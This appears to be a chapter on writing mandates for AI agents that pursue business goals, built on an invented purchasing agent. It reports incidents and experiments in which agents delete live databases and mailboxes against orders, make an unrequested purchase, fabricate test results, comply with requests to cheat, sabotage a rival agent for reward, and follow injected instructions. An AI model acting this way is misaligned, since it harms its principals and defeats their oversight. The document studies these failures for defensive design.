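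Kerr's other cases vary in strength. Broward County, Florida, paid psychiatrists $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incompetent and $125 for finding the person competent. In 1993, 570 of its 598 completed proceedings ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr gives no figure for a county that paid the same fee either way, so we can't tell from his account how many of the findings the higher fee caused.

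Two of the causes Kerr identifies apply directly to purchasing. Managers like simple standards they can count, and some parts of a job are easier to see than others. A lower price shows up in the distributor's accounts as soon as the invoice arrives. The cost of a late delivery is spread across lost sales, overtime and annoyed customers, and the accounts have no line for the total.

Boettger and Greer (1994) argue in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sophisticated way to do it. A purchasing department might reward savings, for example, and trust its experienced buyers not to ruin the delivery schedule. But this works only if the buyers know what their boss is hoping for. An AI agent given only the savings target may have no way to find out that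 the schedule matters too.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned the same concern into a theory. Their worker divides attention among several kinds of work, and the employer can measure some kinds better than others. In the simplest version, a buyer's pay is

pay = fixed wage + commission rate × measured savings

and the buyer's effort depends only on the total hours worked. Suppose an invented buyer has ten hours a week to divide between bargaining and checking whether suppliers are reliable. The first five hours of either are worth $100 each to the company, and further hours are worth $40 each. An even split produces $1,000 a week. With any commission at all on measured savings, the buyer spends all ten hours bargaining, because both jobs are equally tiring and only one of them pays extra. The company then gets $700. A flat wage is better by $300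 a week, provided the buyer is willing to work the ten hours for it. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the rewards should be for the other parts.

A target that counts only prices can still distort an AI agent's choices, even though the agent doesn't run short of time the way a human buyer does and can bargain with one supplier while checking another's record. The cheapest supplier may not be the most reliable, however much computing the agent uses.

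Suppose the agent in the invented company is considering two plans for reaching the original target of $500,000. The distributor receives 6,000 deliveries a year, 97% of which now arrive on time, and each additional late delivery costs it $500.

| Plan (invented figures) | Measured saving | Unmeasured cost of delays | True gain | Deliveries on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the cheapest suppliers | $520,000 | $300,000 | $220,000 | 87% |
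| Renegotiate with present suppliers | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 | 97% |

Only the first plan meets the target, so an agent that follows the target picks it, leaving the company $180,000 worse off than under the second. Suppose the director adds a floor, a minimum level for something she values. If the floor requires at least 95% of deliveries to arrive on time, the agent has to reject the first plan and choose the second.

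She could also subtract a charge for each late delivery from the agent's measured savings. The first plan causes 600 extra late deliveries and saves $120,000 more on paper, so any charge above $200 would make the agent choose the other plan. She can set such a charge if she knows that a late delivery costs well over $200, even if she doesn't know that the true cost is $500. A charge also discourages waste that the floor permits. With the floor alone, the agent could let on-time deliveries slip from 97% to 95% for a small discount, and the extra 120 late deliveries would cost the company $60,000. A floor still protects her if she has badly underestimated the cost of delays, so it makes sense to use both.

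With the floor added, neither plan satisfies the whole mandate. The second falls $100,000 short of the target. If the director hasn't said whether the target or the floor takes priority, the agent may look for a third plan that satisfies both only on paper, such as asking the warehouse to accept later delivery dates so that fewer deliveries count as late. She should state that the floor comes first and that she would rather hear about a missed target than get a plan like that. The warehouse, not the agent, should record which deliveries were late.

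Holmstrom and Milgrom also advise that restrictions can substitute for rewards where performance is hard to assess, which supports using floors and prohibitions when nobody can quantify the harm. They recommend grouping the easily measured work into one job and the rest into another. For instance, the agent could search for the best price among approved suppliers, while a person decides which suppliers are reliable enough to approve.

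### Whether specific targets do harm

If targets cause so much trouble, the director might do better to ask the agent to do its best. Psychologists have argued about this for years, but about human workers. Hundreds of experiments have found that people perform better with specific, challenging goals than with vague ones. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) accepts that finding but argues that goals also have serious and systematic side effects. In the early 1990s, Sears set its auto repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. Ford set out to build a car, the Pinto, that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. In the rush to sell it, managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had done, and the car's fuel tank could catch fire in a collision.

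Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the best-known researchers in the field, replied that same year with an article asking whether the critics had abandoned good scholarship. As CBS News summarized it, they objected that the critics relied too much on anecdotes. They also asked whether the one experiment that directly linked goals to cheating was typical. In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez and her coauthors conceded that it was not typical, but said that most goal-setting experiments give participants no chance to cheat and so could not have found cheating.

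Locke and Latham are right about the corporate scandals, which show that a target can contribute to great harm but not how often it does, since firms with similar quotas and no scandal rarely make the news. Later experiments have not settled whether goals encourage cheating. Keith (2018) repeated and extended an American laboratory study and did not find the expected effects on unethical behavior, but her 101 participants were spread over six conditions, and about 17 per condition is too few to rule out a moderate effect. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, found that learning goals, which direct people to work out how to do something well, reduced unethical behavior without reducing performance.

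Both sides agree that specific goals narrow people's attention, which matters more for a mandate than the dispute over cheating. *Goals Gone Wild* describes an experiment by Staw and Boettger in which students proofread a paragraph containing grammar and content errors. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those told to correct one kind. An AI agent's focus may not narrow for the same psychological reasons, but telling it to fix the grammar also gives it less reason to fix anything else. The sensible compromise is to keep the numerical target and state the purpose next to it, so the agent has some basis for noticing what the target omits.

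Goals can also discourage further work once they are met. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a study of New York taxi drivers who aimed to earn a fixed amount each day. On rainy days, when more people wanted a taxi, they reached it early and went home. If the distributor's agent has saved $500,000 by August, the mandate needs to specify whether it should keep looking for savings.

### Goals that make cheating easier to request

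A director may leave something out of a mandate by accident, but a vague goal can also suit a delegator who would rather not say exactly what she wants. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

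In the first two studies, participants saw ten die rolls and were paid by what they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The second group instructed the machine by writing a rule for each number on the die, choosing one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, or setting its goal on a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

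| How participants reported the die rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through a machine that followed their rules | About 75% |
| Through a machine that learned from examples | About 50% |
| Through a machine to which they gave a goal | About 15% |

The pattern was almost identical whether participants had to delegate or chose to. Köbis and colleagues explain it by people's moral discomfort with cheating. Someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the details to the machine without facing the lie, as they would have to if they wrote a rule to report every roll of one as a six.

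The stakes were tiny, since the true rolls added up to 35 cents and cheating could add at most 25 more. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so the last figure may overstate the cheating, although the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead. The dial controlled a simple algorithm, so these two studies are evidence about how people behave when they set goals for machines, not about how AI agents pursue those goals.

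Later studies used language models. In one, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent. About a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as in the group that wrote rules, and they asked the AI for no more cheating than they asked the human. People seem to ask for less cheating when they have to write a sentence than when they set a dial. That is a reason to write out an agent's mandate in full and to be wary of software that sets the agent's priorities with a slider.

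Human and AI agents both nearly always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat to the maximum, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, even though the humans would have earned a bonus by complying. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax game in which participants earned money and declared their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. Here people did ask for slightly more cheating from AI agents, wanting them to declare 83% of their income on average, compared with 85% for human agents. In this game, 26% of humans and 61% of GPT-4 agents complied with requests for full cheating. The models' lower compliance than in the first comparison suggests that they do apply norms to fill gaps, and do so more readily when the norm is as familiar as paying taxes.

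Köbis and colleagues also tested whether adding a message would make four models more honest. They tried a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an explicit ban on misreporting "under any circumstances". They placed each message either in the developer's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the messages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating in the die-roll task unless the explicit ban came at the end of the request. Putting the ban there also worked best in the tax game.

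All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates are a poor guide to current agents. The direction of change is uncertain, since the three newer models responded less to the messages than GPT-4 did. The results about people don't depend on the model and should last longer. A company can test its own agent cheaply by running simulated negotiations in which a lie would win a discount, with and without a ban on lying. In the meantime, forbidding particular acts by name takes almost no effort. "Do not mention a rival offer that you have not received" is a better clause than "negotiate ethically", and to write it, the director must also decide whether she wants the agent to bluff.

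### Whether agents ask

A mandate can be much shorter if the agent asks about the cases it doesn't cover. Researchers have studied this mainly in programming, where they can delete part of a specification and see what happens. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did this in *Ambig-SWE* (2025). They found that models did considerably better work when they got the missing information from the user, but had trouble knowing when to ask because they struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones.

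Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested something similar with newer models. They removed important conditions from descriptions of software projects, then gave a model the shortened description and the finished program and asked it to find the decisions that the description no longer covered. One missing condition was a rule for scoring unanswered questions in a test of AI models, where the choice of rule could reverse the models' ranking. Eight models scored between 0.12 and 0.49 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, and between 0.22 and 0.56 with a method that organized the evidence for them. The researchers had told these models to look for gaps, so an agent in the middle of another job would presumably notice fewer.

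Sun and colleagues also used records of real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided on its own, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The models saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision that needed checking. The best score was 0.52 out of 1. Identifying such decisions may be easier or harder in purchasing than in programming, but for now it would be unwise to rely on the instruction "ask if you are unsure", because the agent may be sure and still be wrong about what the director wants.

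A safer mandate lists the situations in which the agent must ask the director, however confident it is. The list should depend on what a mistake would cost. If a question takes ten minutes of the director's time at $120 an hour, it costs $20. A 2% chance of a $5,000 mistake costs $100 on average, so the agent should ask, but a 10% chance of a $50 mistake costs only $5, so it should go ahead. The mandate must also specify what the agent should do while it waits, because a supplier's offer may expire before the director answers. The agent should usually keep the existing arrangement, even if that means losing a discount.

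Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask questions might one day serve as a sign that its aims match those of the people it works for, since a badly aligned system has more to lose from being corrected. They add that counting questions wouldn't be enough, because a system could ask about matters on which everyone agrees and stay silent about the rest. For example, an agent might ask the director about tape 30 times a week and never ask about contracts.

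### What a usable mandate contains

Armies have long given orders that leave the means open. Prussian officers developed the practice in the nineteenth century, and the U.S. Army now calls it mission command. A commander explains the purpose of an operation and the result she wants, assigns each subordinate a mission and resources, and leaves most of the method to them. The statement of purpose, known as the commander's intent, matters most when the plan fails. Officers sent to take a bridge may stop if they find it gone, but they will look for another crossing if they know the purpose is to get supplies across the river.

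The same reasoning supports giving an AI agent a purpose as well as a target. But mission command relies on officers who have trained together for years, share a doctrine, trust one another and answer for what they do. They are also expected to depart from an order that no longer serves its purpose, partly because they may be unable to reach their commander in battle. The distributor's agent can message the director in seconds, so it has much less need for that freedom. She also has much less reason to trust its judgment in using it. If the agent thinks a rule in its mandate defeats the purpose, it should follow the rule and tell her.

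A usable mandate for an AI agent has seven parts:

- The purpose explains why the delegator wants the result, and includes the local knowledge that a long-serving employee would have.
- The measure defines what counts as success, who records it and what to do if the agent reaches the target early or can't reach it at all.
- Floors protect the things that the measure leaves out.
- Forbidden means are specific acts that the agent must not use even if they would work.
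- Cases for escalation are the situations in which the agent must ask first, with instructions for what to do while it waits.
- The budget covers what the agent may commit on the company's behalf, and also what it may use up in software fees and other people's time.
- The end date is when the authority lapses unless someone renews it.

The mandate should have an end date, even though the agent can keep working indefinitely. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, terms can be left open on purpose, but the director can put off hard questions this way only if she knows when she will come back to them. An end date also limits the damage if the company's needs change and nobody tells the agent. Because an annual target rewards savings that raise next year's costs, the measure should count those costs too.

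Each new clause in the mandate covers more situations, but it takes time to write and can conflict with another clause. If the director specifies too much, she is back to delegating tasks. She should spend most of her effort on the floors and the cases for escalation, since those cover many unforeseen events. A single rule about decisions that are hard to undo might cover all of the 100 unlikely events that weren't worth a clause each.

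### A mandate for the purchasing agent

The invented mandate below covers only the $6 million of standard supplies, so its target is a smaller $300,000. If renegotiation can save 4%, as it would across the whole company in the earlier example, the agent can expect to save $240,000 without harming deliveries, so the mandate accepts that result. It begins with a learning goal, in the hope that the agent and the director will discover what the mandate has missed before any money is at stake.

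| Part | Text of the invented mandate |
|---|---|
| Purpose | We want to spend less on standard supplies so that we can hold our own prices next year. Customers stay with us because we deliver on time, and a saving that puts this at risk is not worth having. We plan to change our packaging next year. Northside Paper costs more than its rivals but kept supplying us through the flood, and we want to keep it as a supplier. |
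| Scope | You may buy standard supplies that we reorder every month. For custom packaging, collect bids and recommend one, but do not accept any. Do not buy or seek quotes for forklift brake parts. |
| First six weeks | Change nothing. Report what we pay for each item, how reliable each supplier has been, and which instructions in this mandate seem unclear or contradictory. |
| Measure | Save $300,000 by December 31, compared with last year's prices for the same goods in the quantities we buy this year. Subtract $500 for each late delivery above last year's number, and any cost that a decision pushes into next year. The finance department calculates the result. If you reach the target early, keep looking for savings. If you can't reach it within the rules below, tell me. A saving of $240,000 that respects them is a good result. |
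| Floors | At least 95% of deliveries must arrive by the date the warehouse first asked for, according to the warehouse's own records. No item may be out of stock for more than two working days. Goods must meet the present specifications. These floors take priority over the target. |
| Forbidden means | Do not tell a supplier anything false, and do not mention a rival offer that you have not received. Do not show one supplier's prices to another. Do not split an order to stay under a limit. Do not ask the warehouse to change a delivery date or a record. Do not delay payments beyond the agreed terms. |
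| Ask me first | Ask before you place an order above $5,000, buy from a new supplier, drop an existing one, or agree to anything that lasts more than three months or carries a cancellation fee. Ask if two parts of this mandate conflict, or if it does not cover a decision that would cost more than $1,000 to undo. Until I answer, keep the existing arrangement, even if an offer expires. |
| Budget | You may place orders of up to $500,000 a month in total. You may use up to $1,000 a month in software fees and four hours a week of my staff's time, including the time they spend answering your questions. |
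| End date | This mandate ends on December 31, or on the day we change the model you run on, if that comes first. After that, go back to matching invoices. The purchasing staff will place the orders until I sign a new mandate. |
| Owner | The managing director answers for this mandate and may change it or stop your work at any time. |

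## How agents overstep their mandates

Under the hypothetical mandate, the purchasing agent must not split orders and must ask before agreeing to anything longer than three months. If its accounts don't enforce these limits, the company is relying on the agent to obey them. An agent that disobeys has overstepped even if no harm follows. There are many public reports of overstepping, but most of the well-known ones come from programming, and people dispute important details of several.

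### Five reported cases, one of them doubtful

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had asked it to build a user interface for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article on a University of Alicante blog. The agent could also change the live database. Lemkin declared a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as meant to prevent any changes to live systems. On the ninth day of the trial, he found that the agent had deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

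The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, and he seems to have believed it. But The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a way to return a project, including its database, to an earlier state. Dhaka Stream reported that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and said that a backup could restore everything in one click. Lemkin got his data back. The agent had also fabricated test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, so its reports on its own work were unreliable.

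In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an agent running on her home computer, to her email. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox, but in her real one the agent started moving old mail to the trash in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot in which she asks the agent from her phone what it is doing and then tells it three times to stop. The agent continued until she ran to the computer.

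Yue blamed compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit within the amount of text a model can handle. Her inbox was large enough to trigger it, and the instruction to wait got lost. She was not certain that this was the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told another user she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one.

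Accounts of the damage also differ. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. The commands in the screenshot move mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps it for 30 days, so permanent loss seems doubtful.

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its live database on April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent had been doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent was running in the programming tool Cursor on the model Claude Opus 4.6. When its login details didn't match, it decided to fix the problem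 by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete anything.

In nine seconds, one command deleted the volume that held the live database, apparently along with the backups. The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. He wrote publicly to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but rental firms spent the next day facing customers whose bookings had vanished. Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

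Crane and Railway disagree about whether the key could have been more limited. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict what a key could do. Abdelwahab says Railway had narrower kinds of key and this was the broadest, though he concedes that Railway had not made the choice clear. Both sides agree that nobody had asked the agent to delete a database and that the key gave it far more power than its work required.

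Agents can also overstep by buying something they were only asked to find. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood. Operator bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart and charged about $31 to his card.

The deletion of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, was probably not a case of an AI agent overstepping its mandate. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server, according to Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. No report describes the task the agent was supposedly given. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from November 22 to 2027 so that editors could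 recut the season from the surviving raw footage. TV4's investigation found human error, a failed backup and no AI involvement, as Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4 has a reputation to protect, but a named executive citing an investigation is better evidence than unnamed sources.

### Mostly tasks, not goals

The four confirmed cases all began as bounded tasks: building a front end, suggesting which emails to delete, doing a routine job in a test system, and finding cheap eggs. The agents overstepped because they still chose their own steps, which is good evidence that a narrow assignment is not enough to keep an agent in bounds.

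Incident reports are weaker evidence about open-ended goals than about specific tasks. With a task, anyone can see when the agent has gone too far, as when Yue asked for suggestions and the agent made deletions instead. When the distributor's agent drops a supplier to save money, it may take months to tell whether that was good judgment or a mistake. Few people report a poor purchasing decision to an incident database, so failures with open-ended goals are probably underreported.

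Wang and colleagues include one agent with a business goal, which ran an office vending operation for three weeks. Its customers talked it into setting prices to zero, giving away stock and buying a live fish, until the venture went broke. The agent's job included setting prices and choosing stock, so most of these bad decisions were its to make, and a check for forbidden actions might have found nothing wrong.

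An open-ended goal gives an agent more chances to overstep because the work can continue for months. A purchasing agent that makes 200 decisions a week makes 10,400 a year. If it oversteps in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, a rate invented for illustration, it has about a 65% chance of overstepping at least once that year.

### What incident collections can show

Wang and colleagues compared failures at different levels of autonomy, using 695 incidents from two public databases, covering 2016 to 2026. They sorted the incidents by how much the system did before a person was next involved. In 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person took part at every step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. The researchers identified 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred at both levels. The table shows the six most relevant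 to delegation, and one incident can count in several rows.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| The system went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Nobody noticed an error before it affected later work or other people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The failure was visible, but too late to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
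| Access or authority given for one purpose spread to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| The people affected could not undo or repair the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

Going beyond the request accounts for the same share of cases in both groups, but the consequences differ. In one low-autonomy case, a student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The result was offensive, but she could reject it, whereas the journalist with the eggs had already paid. An agent can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In Wang and colleagues' account of an incident at Amazon, a coding agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes. It deleted and rebuilt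 part of the system, and customers in mainland China lost a cloud service for about 13 hours.

These percentages are shares of reported failures, so a company can't use them to estimate how likely its own agent is to fail. That would require the total number of failures and the number of jobs, and the databases contain neither. Wang and colleagues warn that public records may overrepresent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, and that failures companies catch internally rarely appear. The researchers' search also missed some relevant incidents in the databases. They checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that it missed roughly 230 in all.

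Incident reports alone can't establish how often agents fail, because nobody knows what share of failures is reported or how many jobs agents have done. Suppose a database lists 20 purchasing failures. If those are a tenth of all the failures and agents did 2 million purchasing jobs, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If they are half of the failures and agents did 400 million jobs, the rate is 1 in 10 million.

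Comparisons over time have the same weakness, since reports may rise only because more people are using agents. The comparison in the table is also partly between older and newer products, because most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent. The collections are most useful as a list of things that can go wrong, which a company can check its plans against.

### How often agents overstep in tests

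Experiments can measure how often agents overstep because the researchers know how many jobs they ran. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They rebuilt each case as a job in a simulated workplace, then made 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, making 286 jobs in all. For each job they specified the user's instruction, what would count as finishing and which acts would count as overstepping. Nothing blocked those acts, but the agent could always finish without them. It could also ask a simulated user, who would refuse any improper proposal.

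Zhang and colleagues sorted the pressures in these cases into 14 types. The table pairs each with an invented example for the purchasing agent.

| Pressure | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The instruction leaves its extent unclear | "Tidy up the supplier list", with no word on which suppliers may go |
| A phrase has two plausible meanings | "Clear the old invoices" could mean pay them or delete them |
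| An expired instruction still seems to apply | Last winter's order to stockpile tape is still in the agent's notes |
| Goals conflict and nobody has ranked them | Buy only from the cheapest supplier, but keep all the present ones |
| Two of the user's settings disagree | The account renews contracts automatically, but the latest message says to ask first |
| Information from another job looks relevant | The agent applies a price limit from a different contract |
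| There is too much material to keep track of | A restriction at the start of 900 pages of quotes drops out of view |
| Something outside the task sits next to it | An overdue order for forklift parts appears among the packaging orders |
| The proper route is slower than a shortcut | An "urgent" button skips the approval form |
| The software has changed | A button that used to save a draft now sends the order |
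| The social setting has changed | A supplier has joined what was an internal email discussion |
| Someone without authority makes it sound reasonable | A warehouse worker says the director won't mind |
| Malicious text gives a command | Hidden words in a supplier's quote tell the agent to accept it |
| Malicious text fakes an authorization | A forged memo raises the agent's spending limit |

Four recent models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Z.ai, each did all 286 jobs at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks. The agents overstepped in 1,315 of the 6,864 runs (19.2%). The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). The framework mattered for some models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in about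 14% of runs in two frameworks and 19% in the third.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. That is true only of tasks like theirs, which were all derived from cases where an agent had already overstepped and all contain some pressure to do so. Many ordinary jobs contain no such pressure. On the other hand, the researchers counted only the acts on their lists and stopped each run after about five minutes or 35 turns. Work that lasts for months might go wrong in ways they could not observe. The 19.2% rate is therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting what will happen in a particular company.

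One of those comparisons is between ordinary pressures and attacks. In 87 matched pairs of jobs, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under an ordinary pressure and in 17.6% of runs when someone had planted malicious text. All four models overstepped more often under ordinary pressure. A company that guards its purchasing agent only against dishonest suppliers would miss the pressures that led to more overstepping in this test.

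Agents overstepped their mandates in 19.1% of the runs they completed, almost exactly the overall rate. They were not clearly less likely to overstep when an act would cause direct harm. In 91 matched pairs, the rate was 17.9% for harmful acts and 20.8% for harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs where they didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents decided when to ask, and more cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs where the agent asked the user a question, it asked its first question only after it had first overstepped.

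Zhang and colleagues also repeated 30 of the jobs three times with every combination. The agent overstepped at least once in 24% of these sets of three. If each run had an independent 19% chance of an overstep, the figure would have been about 47%. An agent that oversteps on a job therefore seems likely to do so again on the same job. A company testing its own agent could find many of the jobs that cause trouble by running a few realistic rehearsals.

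### When the target makes overstepping pay

Sometimes an agent has a reason to overstep because its own target rewards it. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested this with pairs of agents that were each preparing a software release on a shared platform. Each agent had a written assignment covering only its own release, but the platform also let it cancel the other's work. Some agents received a reward that depended on their own result alone. For others it depended on the difference between the two:

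reward = 50 + (own score − other agent's score) / 2

Suppose one agent is about to miss its deadline and score 0 while the other scores 100. The first agent's reward is 50 − 50, or 0. If it cancels the other agent's work, both score 0 and its reward rises to 50.

Kanchi also varied how the software presented the option to cancel the other agent's work. Every agent had the tool to do this, but only some saw the action in a list of options, and only some of those lists stated its consequence. Kanchi ran each combination 52 times per model.

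| Reward depends on | Action listed | Consequence stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Difference between the two | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Difference between the two | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Permission alone never led an agent to interfere. The competitive reward gave agents a reason to interfere, and the list of options gave them the idea. In 88% of interference cases, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its standing against the other agent in its written reasoning. Kanchi does not claim to know why listing mattered so much, but a model may be more likely to choose from the options it is given than to work out a new use for a tool.

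The setting made honest work look unrewarding. The agent that started behind didn't finish its own release in any of 1,247 episodes, although simulations showed it could. So the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would sabotage another when it had a good chance of succeeding honestly.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 episodes, though some of those episodes did not list interference as an action. When the models explained themselves, they mostly said that interfering would be harmful or unfair, and much less often that the other agent's work was outside their assignment. A model that refuses because an act seems harmful or unfair might still overstep when the act looks harmless. For example, the purchasing agent could sign a three-year contract that seemed good for both sides.

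The distributor's mandate measures savings against last year's prices, so the agent has no reason to harm a colleague. The danger would be greater if the company ran one agent for each of two warehouses and rewarded whichever saved more. It would be greater still if the ordering software showed a "cancel" button beside the other warehouse's orders, with the amount each cancellation would free up.

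### Telling the causes apart

After an overstep, the director needs to know the cause, because a new clause won't help if the agent ignored the old one. She should work from the mandate as it stood at the time, the log of what the agent read and did, and its account permissions at the time. The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data. The "confession" in Crane's title is text the agent produced after he asked why it had deleted the database, and a model can write a convincing explanation whether or not it is true.

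| Cause | Sign in the records | Reported case | Invented purchasing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the mandate | No clause covers the act | Operator had an instruction to find eggs and apparently none about buying them | The agent lets a supplier use the company's name in an advertisement in return for a discount |
| Lost instruction | A clause forbids the act, but the model no longer had the text when it acted | Yue's order to wait, by her account | A long set of quotes pushes the ban on split orders out of the model's working text |
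| Ignored instruction | A clause forbids the act, and the model still had the text | Probably Replit's code freeze | The agent mentions a rival offer it never received |
| Obstacle the agent worked around | An error, refusal or delay comes just before the first step outside the task | The mismatched login at PocketOS | The approval form fails, so the agent orders by email |
| Excess permission | The agent used access that its work did not require | The key at PocketOS | The agent changes a warehouse record through an administrator's account |

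Several causes can combine in one incident. At PocketOS, the agent met an obstacle and had more permission than it needed, and there may also have been a gap in its rules. Crane says the agent broke its safety rules, but the rule it quoted to him forbids destructive commands in Git, a program for tracking versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, so the rule did not cover it, though most people would see that the same caution applies.

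The loss of Yue's original instruction doesn't by itself explain why the agent kept deleting after she told it to stop. The software may have held her messages back until the running commands finished, or the agent may have received and ignored them. A log of when each message reached the model would show which happened.

When the records don't clearly show why an agent overstepped, the director can rerun the job on a copy of the system with one thing changed. She might restore a sentence missing from the agent's instructions, or fix a login that had failed. If the agent then stays within bounds, the problem she fixed was probably the cause. She should run each version several times, since an agent may overstep on one attempt and not the next.

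Excess permission better explains how much damage an agent could do than why it acted. Kanchi's agents had the same permissions throughout, yet interference ranged from none of 52 episodes to all of them. But the agent at PocketOS could not have deleted the live database without a key that allowed it. Excess permission is also the easiest of these causes to find before anything goes wrong, because the director can compare what the accounts allow with what the work needs when she signs the mandate.

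Suppose the agent in the invented company tries to place a $7,200 order for pallets. The software holds the order for approval because it is above $5,000, and a minute later the agent places two orders for $3,600 each. The log shows that the model still had the full mandate, including the ban on splitting orders, so the agent ignored an instruction. It was also working around an obstacle, since it split the order just after the hold. It had no excess permission, because placing small orders is part of its job. Without the ban, the same two orders would have revealed a gap in the mandate, which the director could have closed by adding one sentence.

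## Setting the limits of the agent's authority

The agent in the invented company was able to split an order, despite the mandate's ban, because the ordering software accepted both $3,600 orders. A written limit works only if the model still has the text, understands it and follows it. If a system outside the model enforces the limit, such as the company's bank or its ordering software, it refuses the action however the model behaves.

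### Written and enforced limits

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that plain-language instructions are not reliable enough to be the only limit on an agent. A phrase such as "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts, instructions can conflict, and an outsider may trick the model into ignoring them. Ordinary software can reliably enforce a rule that makes a folder read-only. A user who puts a credit card number and a budget in a flight-booking agent's instructions depends on the model to stay within the budget. The user can avoid that risk by using a booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit itself.

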